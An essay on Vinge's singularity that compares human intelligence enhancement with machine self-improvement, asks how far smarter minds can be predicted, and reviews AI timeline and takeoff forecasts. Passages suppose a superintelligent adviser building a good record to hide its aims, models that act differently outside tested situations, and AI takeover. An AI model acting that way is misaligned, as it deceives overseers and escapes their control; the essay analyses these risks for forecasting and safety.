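The causes of the Flynn effect matter even more for Hanson's argument. The usual explanations are better nutrition, medical care and schooling, and *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* suggests that the gains from these may have reached a ceiling or begun to diminish. A well-fed child gains little from extra food. These improvements mostly help people reach abilities that humans already had, whereas enhancement is supposed to take them further. The Flynn effect is good evidence that measured ability can rise for a century without a runaway, but it is a poor test of what would happen if people became more intelligent and used that intelligence to redesign their own brains.

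### Would smarter people build AI sooner?

Enhanced people might start an intelligence explosion in machines without ever undergoing one themselves. A reader of *The biological intelligence explosion* expected that a moderately enhanced researcher would eventually find it easier to build an AI from scratch than to enhance human biology further. That AI could then improve itself at the speed of a computer.

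Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, has written one essay on why it might reduce the risk that AI wipes out humanity and another on why it might increase that risk. Both essays assume that advanced AI would be deadly unless somebody first solves the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) uses a short argument called the reversal test to conclude that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. Making people less intelligent would probably not make the world safer from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest.

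Benson-Tilsen adds that a world with millions of geniuses could cure diseases and invent new technology by itself, which would weaken the main reason for taking risks with AI. Smarter AI researchers might also understand the danger sooner and find it harder to ignore warnings from people obviously cleverer than themselves.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* responds to the reversal test by arguing that laws and customs have adapted to people's current intelligence, so a rapid change in intelligence might weaken society's ability to control dangerous technology. The current level would then have a special advantage.

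The essay also explains why enhancement might help AI developers more than the people trying to make AI safe. Work on entirely new kinds of AI depends heavily on difficult ideas, which very intelligent people are good at finding. It can also be done on ordinary computers, where regulators would have trouble noticing it. Persuading the public and negotiating laws depend more on time and patience. Alignment researchers often have to understand one problem before they can start on the next, so many clever newcomers could not simply divide up the work. The newcomers might also take whichever jobs pay most, as many talented people do now.

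Benson-Tilsen also considers that people might become more capable without becoming wiser. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength without an adult's self-control would be a menace. One reader argued that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. This is some evidence that intelligence alone does not make people act on the danger, although many of them may have considered the arguments and disagreed.

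At the present pace of AI, the question may never arise. A child born from a selected embryo in 2027 would turn 25 in 2052, and AI companies are not delaying their work until then. Enhanced people could affect the arrival of superintelligent AI mainly if progress stalled or governments held it back. If progress stalled because the field needed deeper ideas, enhanced researchers would be unusually well placed to supply them. A world of enhanced people without an intelligence explosion might therefore last only a generation or two, unless superintelligent AI is extremely hard to build or people manage to enforce a ban.

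Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, did not think a ban could last. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got it first. This argument is a serious problem for any ban that some countries refuse to join, but it is less decisive against an agreement covering the largest data centres, because their energy use and chips make them hard to hide.

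### Halting AI and enhancing people first

Some writers want to create such a world. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt to the development of advanced AI. An online supplement to the book, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, recommends investing in human enhancement, among other things, during the halt. They think the alignment problem can be solved, but not by today's researchers, who too often believe they have a solution when they don't. The supplement compares these researchers to alchemists who sincerely believed they were close to making gold.

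The hope is that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice their own biases and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't. They could then get alignment right on the first attempt, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is the only attempt anyone will get. They would need to be clever enough to build a safe superintelligent machine, but not superintelligent themselves.

Most AI companies would rather have AI help with alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI that could solve a problem too hard for the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that nobody could reliably check its answer. Anthropic's agents have beaten human researchers on one alignment problem, but people had given them a clear way to score the results, which the harder parts of alignment may not have.

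*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal for biologists, investors and policymakers to get in touch, adds that smarter people could also help by writing better treaties and laws. The proposal has begun to attract some money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to charities, chose "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment" as one of three special themes for 2026 and planned to give about $2–4 million in that round. Benson-Tilsen guesses that developing powerful genetic enhancement would cost roughly $200 million to $1 billion.

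Time is the most obvious difficulty. Benson-Tilsen thinks that with that much money, the technology might be ready in five to ten years. The first children would then need about 25 years to grow up, and Yudkowsky and Soares want them to have years or decades to work on the problem. One of Benson-Tilsen's readers, who was more cautious, thought a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood safely before doctors tried for gains of even 20 to 30 points in the next. The reader's wild guess was that this would take about 50 years.

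AI development might therefore have to stop for half a century, whereas Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for powerful new models. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the plan cannot work alongside an AI race. They add that people who dislike human enhancement can still support the halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that modestly enhanced people would be much easier to understand than an AI because they would have the same kind of brain and basic emotions as everyone else. This is reasonable, but human emotions include ambition, and a small group able to build superintelligence would have an extraordinary opportunity to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this worry is justified. They recommend enhancing people slowly, starting with those who are visibly altruistic, and placing them in well-designed institutions. But nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic,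 so the project would have to enhance many children and choose among them as adults. The people it rejected would be just as intelligent as those it chose.

It would also be hard to make the plan fair. Benson-Tilsen argues that everyone should have access to enhancement, and that restricting it to morally good people would be wrong and largely unworkable. If only a few people had it, they could escape the control of everyone else. But open access would produce some enhanced people who wanted to build AI as fast as possible, so a fairer plan would make the halt on AI development harder to maintain. The children could not consent to the plan. Their parents might have them partly to solve the alignment problem, but even a brilliant child might prefer to do something else, such as play music.

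### If neither loop runs

There might also be neither self-improving machines nor enhanced people. In the version Vinge considered in 1993, engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers, and hardware would stop improving at its old rate by the early 2000s. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge thought this would probably feel like a golden age and would also be the end of progress. He compared it to the future predicted by the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who had written that developing transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his forecast.

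Enhanced people far more intelligent than anyone now living could also meet Stent's exception and end the plateau, even if each generation took 25 years to improve on the last. For the plateau to last, both AI and human enhancement would have to fail. Computers did not stall in the way Vinge described, and AI now does much of the work of designing better AI. A plateau could still come later, at a much higher level of technology, if AI research ran out of affordable improvements and parents did not want smarter children.

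## Can people predict anything about minds smarter than their own?

If neither machines nor people reached superintelligence, the future would be about as hard to forecast as it has always been. Vinge overstated how much smarter minds would change this when he claimed that nobody could know anything about the world they went on to make. People can often predict what a more intelligent agent will achieve if they know what it wants, even when they have no idea how it will succeed. They can sometimes check its work too, but checking it doesn't always mean understanding it, as mathematicians found in 2026.

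### The opaque wall and the goldfish

Vinge came to the problem as a novelist. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out what technology will really do, and they used to set their most extravagant ideas millions of years ahead. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that these writers increasingly "felt an opaque wall across the future", and that it was close. He said that galactic empires had once seemed to belong to beings greater than humans, and that now even empires within the solar system seemed to. In *Singular Visionary* (1995), he told Wired editor Kevin Kelly that he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

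In 1998 Vinge explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity, where he took it to suggest a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He did not mean that anything would become infinite.

Vinge's favourite illustration appears in an interview that More reprinted in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to 1997, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and he would probably love it, but a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". In the science-fiction magazine Lightspeed, Vinge added that earlier inventions also had unexpected consequences, but people could understand them once they happened.

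Vinge's comparison is about explanation, not forecasting. Twain couldn't have predicted most of 1997 either, but Vinge's point is that he could have understood it on arrival. Prediction also doesn't require understanding. A dog that sees its owner pick up the car keys expects a trip, though it knows nothing about engines. So even if people were to superintelligences as goldfish are to people, people might still be able to predict some things about superintelligences.

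### What the critics replied

In the 1998 exchange that Hanson organized, Vinge's unknowability claim drew more criticism than anything else he had said. Bostrom pointed out that the claim means people know little about the world after the singularity and also cannot find out. Anyone who believed that would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not predict the effect of anything they did now.

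A discouraging conclusion can still be true, so this does not refute Vinge. But it suggests that he never fully believed smarter minds would be completely unpredictable. His 1993 essay compares the people who start the singularity to someone who sets off an avalanche, and argues that they could still influence where it goes. He admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious, but his advice is useful only if people have some chance of telling a good nudge from a bad one.

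Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing superintelligences would follow economic logic in some respects. He thought knowing the makers' values would allow more detailed forecasts. People might resemble goldfish in being unable to imagine what life in such a world felt like, but they could still predict much of what its inhabitants did.

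Bostrom's prediction about space conflicts with one of Vinge's ideas. Vinge suggested to Kelly that people see no alien civilizations because advanced ones become too strange to interact with. If Bostrom is right, advanced civilizations would be hard to miss, so the fact that people see none suggests that none has arisen nearby. Both views fit the lack of sightings, so it can't be used to decide between them.

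Hal Finney, a programmer, disputed the comparison. In a mailing-list post collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he wrote that insects, which are even simpler than goldfish, probably understand nothing, but their instincts amount to a rough model of the world that often applies to humans. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people, who do sometimes try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches have lived off humanity for thousands of years. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about far greater minds.

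This is a good argument that prediction does not require understanding, but insects had a very long time to adapt. Dodos had never met a predator like us, and their lack of fear helped kill them off. People meeting the first superintelligence would be more like the dodos, except that they can reason about it beforehand.

Hanson based his reply on that ability to reason. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of any abstract thought, not because it ranks a certain distance below them on a scale of intelligence. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of ideas, and restricted ones. Humans, in his view, are general systems. Even a very stupid computer program can handle almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail, and people also have a well-developed science of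 minds. They can divide up problems that are too complicated for one person. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, remarked that reportedly nobody fully understands a Boeing 747, yet people build and fly them.

Hanson is probably right that no idea is beyond people in the way that algebra is beyond a goldfish. But "in enough detail" could mean more detail than anyone has time for. A modern AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Someone doing one operation a second with pencil and paper would need about 32 million years to work through one second of the chip's activity. People wouldn't need to follow every step, just as they don't need to follow every electron to understand a telephone, but they would need a much shorter account that keeps the parts they care about. Hanson gives reasons to hope that such an account exists, but he doesn't prove it.

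The physicist Michael Nielsen objected to the word "unknowable". He argued that predicting something only requires judging some futures more likely than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. Forecasts about a world run by AI could be much less reliable than that election forecast and still be useful.

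Nielsen thought the best place to start was with things no mind can do. Under special relativity, faster-than-light signals would allow messages to be sent into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible. Quantum mechanics rules out a machine that copies an unknown quantum state. Researchers noticed this only in 1982, though the physics they used had been known since the 1920s, which suggests that people can find new limits without new physics.

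Theorems in computer science would also limit a superintelligence. One concerns Succinct Circuit Value, a problem Nielsen mentions, in which the task is to find the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Theorists have proved that for any ordinary algorithm, the work grows exponentially with the length of the description in at least some cases.

These limits are the most certain knowledge anyone has about superintelligence, but they leave many questions unanswered. For example, knowing that a future government can't send messages faster than light doesn't tell us much about how it will treat its citizens. Nielsen was unsure whether people could say much about future politics and economics, which are hard to forecast even now.

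### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the idea that any mind with human-level thought could understand higher ones, at least slowly and in general terms. He stood by the mild claim that progress would become harder to understand, and held the stronger version only as an intuition.

In an exasperated post to the list, Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did. That is slightly unfair, because a loss of understanding is a more specific prediction than "big changes". But Vinge's mild claim no longer rules out prediction, and it is compatible with a great deal of successful forecasting.

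Vinge also said he had come to find a less mysterious kind of superhuman more plausible. People are conscious of only a small part of what their minds do. The conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, while its ideas came from far more powerful unconscious processes. Such a creature would be something like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People could perhaps get to know it and learn what it wanted. Hanson's argument assumes that somebody can also explain why its hunches were right. But people might never learn why, because the creature wouldn't know either, just as most people can't explain how they recognize a face.

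Vinge kept speculating about life after the singularity because he enjoyed it and thought it could be a matter of life and death if the transition was slow. But ten years later he told Orban (2024), in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that he was still more strongly on the side of an event horizon than most people.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Chess makes it easier to see what people can and cannot predict. Players' strength is measured by Elo ratings, and the expected score of a player whose rating is *D* points higher than the opponent's is

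1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. The weaker player can know this before the game starts and still be unable to name the moves that will win it. A weaker player who could reliably find those moves would have a higher rating.

We can measure uncertainty about the result in bits. If we ignore draws, a game between evenly matched players has one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss, and the uncertainty falls as the gap in strength grows.

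| Rating lead | Stronger player's expected score | Uncertainty about who wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 200 | 76% | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 91% | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 99% | 0.08 bits |

The weaker player is far more uncertain about the moves than about the winner. If they consider four replies equally likely at each turn, their uncertainty is two bits per move, or 80 bits over a game of 40 moves. They have almost no chance of predicting every move, but a very good chance of naming the winner.

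Writers on AI use the term Vingean uncertainty for being unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident of the result it will get. For example, the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy writes in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that the engineers behind the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its move on any given turn, only that it would try to win.

The method works only if we know the goal. If a grandmaster has taken a bribe to lose, or wants to give a child an enjoyable game, the 91 percent prediction is useless. Greater skill then makes the prediction even less accurate, because a grandmaster who wants to lose will do so very reliably and may hide it well. Elo ratings are also based on past games, and a new kind of mind would have no such record. And if two equally strong superintelligences oppose each other, we can't predict which will succeed just from knowing what both want.

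In chess, only the result matters, but with real-world goals it also matters how they are reached. Yampolskiy points out that such a goal can be reached in countless ways, most of them with harmful side effects. Someone who asks a powerful machine to end traffic jams might correctly predict that the jams will end, without knowing whether the machine will end them by preventing people from driving.

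People can sometimes infer things about a smarter agent without knowing its goal. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, which imagines explorers who find a giant alien machine. If it has superconducting cables, they can guess that some part of it needs an efficient supply of electricity, even if they don't know what the machine is for. Energy and materials are useful for almost any purpose, so people can reasonably guess that a capable agent will try to get them. That prediction is rough, but it could be very important to anyone who needs the same materials.

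Chess is also unusual in that both players know all the rules. In the real world, a smarter agent may know facts that people don't, and win by a method they would not recognize even if they saw it in advance. Arbital gives the example that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both were equally human. A tenth-century lord who knew that a modern army wanted his castle might correctly predict that he would lose it, but he would be badly wrong to predict that nobody could get in without crossing the moat.

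Predictions about what a smarter mind can't do are therefore safest in fields that people know thoroughly. Arbital suggests that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. The claim needs that qualification because physicists have made tiny amounts of gold from other metals in particle accelerators, which a chemist of 1850 would probably have called impossible.

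### Can anyone prove that a smarter mind is unpredictable?

Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even if they know its final goals. Suppose a person could accurately predict its decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

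The argument assumes that predicting a decision requires the ability to make it. This is fairly plausible for complete prediction, since someone who could predict a grandmaster's move in every possible position could also play like a grandmaster.

It is less plausible if the person has help. A beginner with an exact copy of a chess program could run the copy to see what the original would play, as long as neither used randomness. The beginner could then play as well as the program without becoming any smarter. Yampolskiy could answer that the beginner and the copy together are as strong as the program. That is true, but then the proof shows only that an unaided person can't make the prediction. In practice, this way of predicting a superintelligence is not very reassuring, because it requires running a second one.

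The assumption also fails for many single decisions. A passenger who can't drive a train can still predict from a timetable when the driver will stop. An agent that wants others to rely on it will often make itself predictable, for example by keeping promises, and a superintelligence might have the same reason.

Even where the proof works, it has little to do with superintelligence in particular, since people cannot predict every move of a less intelligent animal such as a cat either. The important question is how much rough prediction remains possible, and Yampolskiy states that his result does not rule out statistical forecasts that are better than chance. He cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, simple programs in which each cell of a grid changes according to its neighbours. The only way to learn exactly what some of these programs will do is to run them,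 but Israeli and Goldenfeld found that a simpler program could still reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some of them.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, which states that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way. The theorem is well established, but it doesn't rule out proofs about individual programs. Engineers often prove that a program will never do a particular thing, especially if they designed it with the proof in mind.

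Safety requires ruling out harmful actions, which can be much easier than predicting the actual ones. Nobody can say what move a strong chess program will play, but its programmers can make sure that it never plays an illegal one. Unpredictability alone therefore doesn't establish Yampolskiy's conclusion that completely safe AI will always be impossible. Harm is much harder to define than an illegal move, however, and complete safety may be impossible for that reason instead.

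### Whose horizon is it?

The limits of prediction depend on who is predicting. Alexander Chislenko, another participant in the 1998 exchange, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer and moves when the observer does. He thought most people had already reached it, since they had no working model of how their own civilization was changing. He also expected large research organizations to foresee more than any of their members alone.

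If the horizon depends on the observer, enhanced people might see further. Michael Lorrey argued on the mailing list that people whose intelligence grew as the singularity approached would get better at imagining what came next, so they would never reach it. Moravec had told Vinge much the same in 1982. He agreed with everything Vinge said except the word "singularity", because he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to see quite clearly from there.

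Vinge largely accepted this. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity, and in 2008 he told Orban that his claims about unintelligibility might be moot if people became smarter along the way. He kept the word "singularity" partly because "horizon" implies that the person looking is still the same person. In Finney and colleagues, he compares extreme enhancement to an embryo growing into a child, and it would be odd to say that the embryo now sees further.

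Prediction also depends on the gap between two minds. In the Elo formula, the expected result stays the same if both players gain 200 points. Enhanced people would predict further ahead only if they narrowed the gap with the minds they were trying to predict, and machines that improve every few months would outpace people who improve once a generation. Enhanced people would also become harder for everyone else to predict, so unenhanced people would be able to foresee less than before.

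People also couldn't predict everything about their own enhanced minds. A version of Yampolskiy's argument applies, since anyone who could already predict every decision of their smarter future self would have little to gain from becoming that person. Moravec might well understand the changes as he was being enhanced, but he couldn't have described all of them beforehand.

### Checking an answer without understanding it

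People can also check what a smarter mind produces. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers million-dollar prizes. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and nobody knew whether they could produce infinite speeds from a smooth start, which is called a blowup. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for roughly 88 hours and found a blowup in a fluid given a smooth push from outside.

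The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, the pieces of words that language models produce. If a token is three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 740 years to read them all. Nobody has to read them to check the finished proof, because the company ran it through Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. People can rely on the result without following the proof or knowing how the agents found it, as long as they trust Lean and make sure that the statement it checked is the one they meant to prove.

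The 166-page paper was hard to follow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed it was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans". That September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, issued a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

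This resembles Twain's situation more than the goldfish's. Gómez-Serrano thought that the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing", so the problem may be the writing more than the readers' ability. Hanson would have expected that, but it supports him only modestly, because an AI that excels at mathematics is not necessarily a superintelligence, and a greater mind might produce proofs that rewriting could not make clear.

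Mathematicians also made a successful prediction in this episode. Martin Hairer, one of the medallists who signed the statement, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next million-dollar problem solved. They foresaw the result without being able to supply the proof, much as a chess player can foresee a defeat.

Checking works well in mathematics because people can state exactly what they want proved before anyone finds a proof. Few other goals can be stated that exactly. Nobody can write "this tax reform will leave people better off" in a form that Lean could check, partly because people disagree about what it means. A government that received a tax plan from a superintelligent adviser would have to understand the reasons for it or rely on the adviser's record. A good record is evidence that the adviser is competent, but it doesn't rule out hidden aims, because a competent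 adviser with hidden aims would also take care to build a good record.

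## How well can each case be forecast?

Slow human enhancement is easier to forecast than a machine intelligence explosion. It is easier to predict when superintelligent minds will arrive, how fast things will change after that, and what the strongest of them will want. Knowing these things would help people prepare a great deal, even if they couldn't predict a superintelligence's every move.

| Case | Timing | Speed | Aims of the strongest minds |
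|---|---|---|---|
| Machine explosion with unenhanced humans | Poor. Serious forecasts run from 2027 to well into the 2030s. | Poor. A year or two is plausible, but it could be much faster or slower. | Poor, unless developers learn to give machines the aims they intend. |
| Enhanced humans without an explosion | Good for the earliest date, about 2050 for embryos selected now. | Good. Each round takes about a generation. | Fair. The motives are human, including the bad ones. |
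| Both | Poor. It depends mostly on the machines. | Poor. The machines set the pace. | Poor. Much depends on who gets there first. |
| Neither | There is no transition to date. | Fair. Past trends are a reasonable guide. | Fair. People stay much as they are. |

### When would a machine explosion begin?

Good wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century. Vinge knew the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, between 2005 and 2030. His forecast may still come true in the four years that remain, although a 25-year range is easy to get right.

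Vinge did better in 1998, when he suggested watching how engineers designed software. He wrote that he would bet against a singularity if they kept to the usual deterministic methods, but that it was probably coming if they turned to less predictable, biological ones. In that case, the most powerful systems in ten or fifteen years might be best described in biological terms. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which developers train instead of writing line by line. The network that set off the present boom won an image-recognition contest in 2012, fourteen years after Vinge's remark.

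*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the next few years, gives a much more exact forecast. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, AI passes the human level in the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but they thought a later date more likely than not. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland explains that when they began writing, the dates matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median (the date he thought the event was as likely to come before as after). By publication, his median had moved later.

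The *AI 2027* authors' forecasts have since moved a long way in both directions. They pushed their dates back during 2025. That November, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus said that AGI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area, would probably not come this decade. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected superintelligence around 2034.

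AI then improved at programming faster than they had expected. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In comments to the project, readers of its August update quoted November 2028 as Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. The project moved its forecasts earlier again in November, after METR's report on Anthropic.

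The scenario has held up better than these swings suggest. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. The scenario's account of early 2026, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. But China does not seem to have merged its AI projects, though it does in the scenario, and the survey used to measure public attention to AI showed no rise. The forecasters are grading their own work, but even a forecast that runs a quarter too fast would be unusually good in this field.

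One of the project's methods shows why the dates change so easily. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their unaided speed. He expected the gain to double every five months, and coding to be fully automated when the speed reached about 20 times the unaided speed, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date would be November 2027. If it doubled every five months but programmers started at only 1.2 times their unaided speed, the top of the range in one METR study, the date would be May 2029.

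A reader objected that making programmers faster does not show that AI can work without them. The objection is partly right. By Amdahl's law, a twentyfold speed-up requires humans to do no more than 5 percent of the work, but that 5 percent could still be indispensable. With Kokotajlo's inputs and this method, the project's full model gave a 10 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before April 2027 and a 10 percent chance that none would arrive until after September 2036.

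Forecasters also disagree about which evidence matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the best-known forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks, and that OpenAI's and Google's internal data show AI doing much worse on messy real work. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable details.

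Both sides may be right about the tasks they measure. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a safety researcher expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage some software tasks that would take a person years, if the results were easy to check. The researcher put the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, up from about 15 percent.

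More data has not brought Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates closer together. A reader of the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noticed this, and Lifland agreed that it was somewhat concerning. The median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was February 2033 in early September. Kokotajlo's date would make Vinge's window a very good forecast, while the Metaculus date would put the event just outside it.

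The date also depends on politics, which these forecasts leave out. The AI Futures Project says its dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. In July the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments took that advice, superintelligence could arrive twelve years later than a 2028 forecast, even if the forecast was right about the technology.

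### How much warning would people get?

Writers on AI call the transition to superintelligence a takeoff. Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have no clear beginning or end, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors.

Suppose the first AI that worries people is ten steps away from superintelligence. If each step takes six months, people have five years to study the new systems, correct their forecasts and pass laws. If each step takes ten hours, the whole transition takes 100 hours. The early systems might show the same signs of danger, but nobody would have time to confirm them and agree on what to do.

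Acceleration can also make people think they have more time than they do. If the first of the ten steps takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole transition takes almost 24 months. After the first step, someone who expected the same pace to continue would think nine years remained, when less than one did.

Vinge found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake. He thought it might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race. In his 1998 arms race scenario, two states each believe that whoever gets superintelligence first will win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours they take enormous risks. Warning does not help much in this scenario, because each side treats it as a reason to hurry.

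A transition of 100 hours looks unlikely for current kinds of AI. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff after accounting for the fact that a company must train a model before it can benefit from a better method. In an earlier version of the project's forecasting model, getting from automated coding to superintelligence took one year under Kokotajlo's assumptions. It took 1.75 years when the project changed only one of them, using Lifland's estimate of how quickly AI improves at choosing promising research.

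A year would be long enough for some useful decisions if people outside the company knew that it had begun. They might not, because the company could use its best models internally and publish little about them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also reports a more alarming forecast from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Because the forecasts are so far apart, Mowshowitz is sensible to advise against both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if events take longer.

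### What would the strongest machines want?

In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's essay, Bostrom suggested a way to predict the long-run future without predicting each step, which he called the track hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so they can influence what the superintelligences value. Superintelligences will have the technology to make the world fit their values and no reason to change their most basic ones. A forecaster therefore needs a list of the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence is made.

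Each of these values has its own end state, a world with as much as possible of what the value favours. Bostrom thought that once events were heading towards one of these end states, they would reach it. For example, if the makers cared only about pleasure, their machines would gradually rearrange all the matter they could reach to produce as much pleasure as possible. Even then, it might be hard to work out what that world would look like. A superintelligence could also devote itself to making park benches, though Bostrom found it hard to see why anyone would build one that did.

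Some values do not specify an end state. For example, a company might build a machine to follow the instructions of an elected government. A forecaster would then have to predict elections to predict what the machine would do. If several superintelligences with different values competed, the result might be a compromise that none of their makers wanted.

The hypothesis also assumes that the makers make no serious mistake, which is its weakest point. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained this way could be honest in every situation its developers tested but behave differently in one they had not thought of.

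Lindsey was writing about current models, and the methods may improve. If they don't, the future might still follow from the first superintelligence's values, as Bostrom said, but we could no longer learn those values by asking its makers about their own. Vinge also expected competition to work against safety, because he thought any rules strict enough to control a superhuman mind would make it clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so rivals would prefer the more dangerous version.

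### Enhanced humans without an explosion

A child selected as an embryo in 2026 will reach working age around 2050. Unless somebody finds a way to enhance adults, that delay is more dependable than any in a forecast about AI. The delay sets only the earliest date for a large effect, because the methods might work badly or few parents might use them. Intelligence tests at age ten predict adult scores fairly well, so forecasters would know about a big gain from a new method more than a decade before the children started their careers.

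It is also easier to predict what enhanced people would want. They would probably care about their families, friends and reputations, and history has many examples of what people do when they gain a large advantage over their neighbours. Many of those examples are grim, which is why Vinge thought a machine built from scratch might be kinder than a "rather sinister elite" of enhanced people.

In his 2005 talk, Vinge said his friend Mike Gannis had made the same case well. Gannis added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and he patted himself on the chest.

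Gannis and Vinge asked which kind of mind would be kinder, but a forecaster wants to know which is more predictable. A designed mind could be kinder than any human and still be harder to predict, because nobody could be sure that the design had worked. Today's AI is also not designed from scratch, since language models learn from human writing, which is full of rivalry and revenge. Companies then train them to succeed at tasks. The models have no evolutionary history of fighting for mates or territory, but they could pick up something like rivalry from their training.

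If one enhanced person in a hundred would use their abilities ruthlessly, a group of a thousand would include about ten such people, and the others would have reason to stop them. A thousand copies of one AI would probably share the same character, so they might all be trustworthy or all be dangerous. This makes the human group easier to forecast, though ten ruthless people of extraordinary ability could do a lot of harm.

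To reduce the danger from an elite, Vinge wanted research on enhancement to be public, since governments could not be stopped from doing it secretly for military purposes, and he wanted as many people as possible to benefit. This would help prevent a small group from getting far ahead, but it would also bring in more people whose aims might conflict. On balance, evolved motives are easier to forecast. It is much less clear that they are safer, and a designed mind would be safer if its makers could reliably give it good aims.

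### Both together

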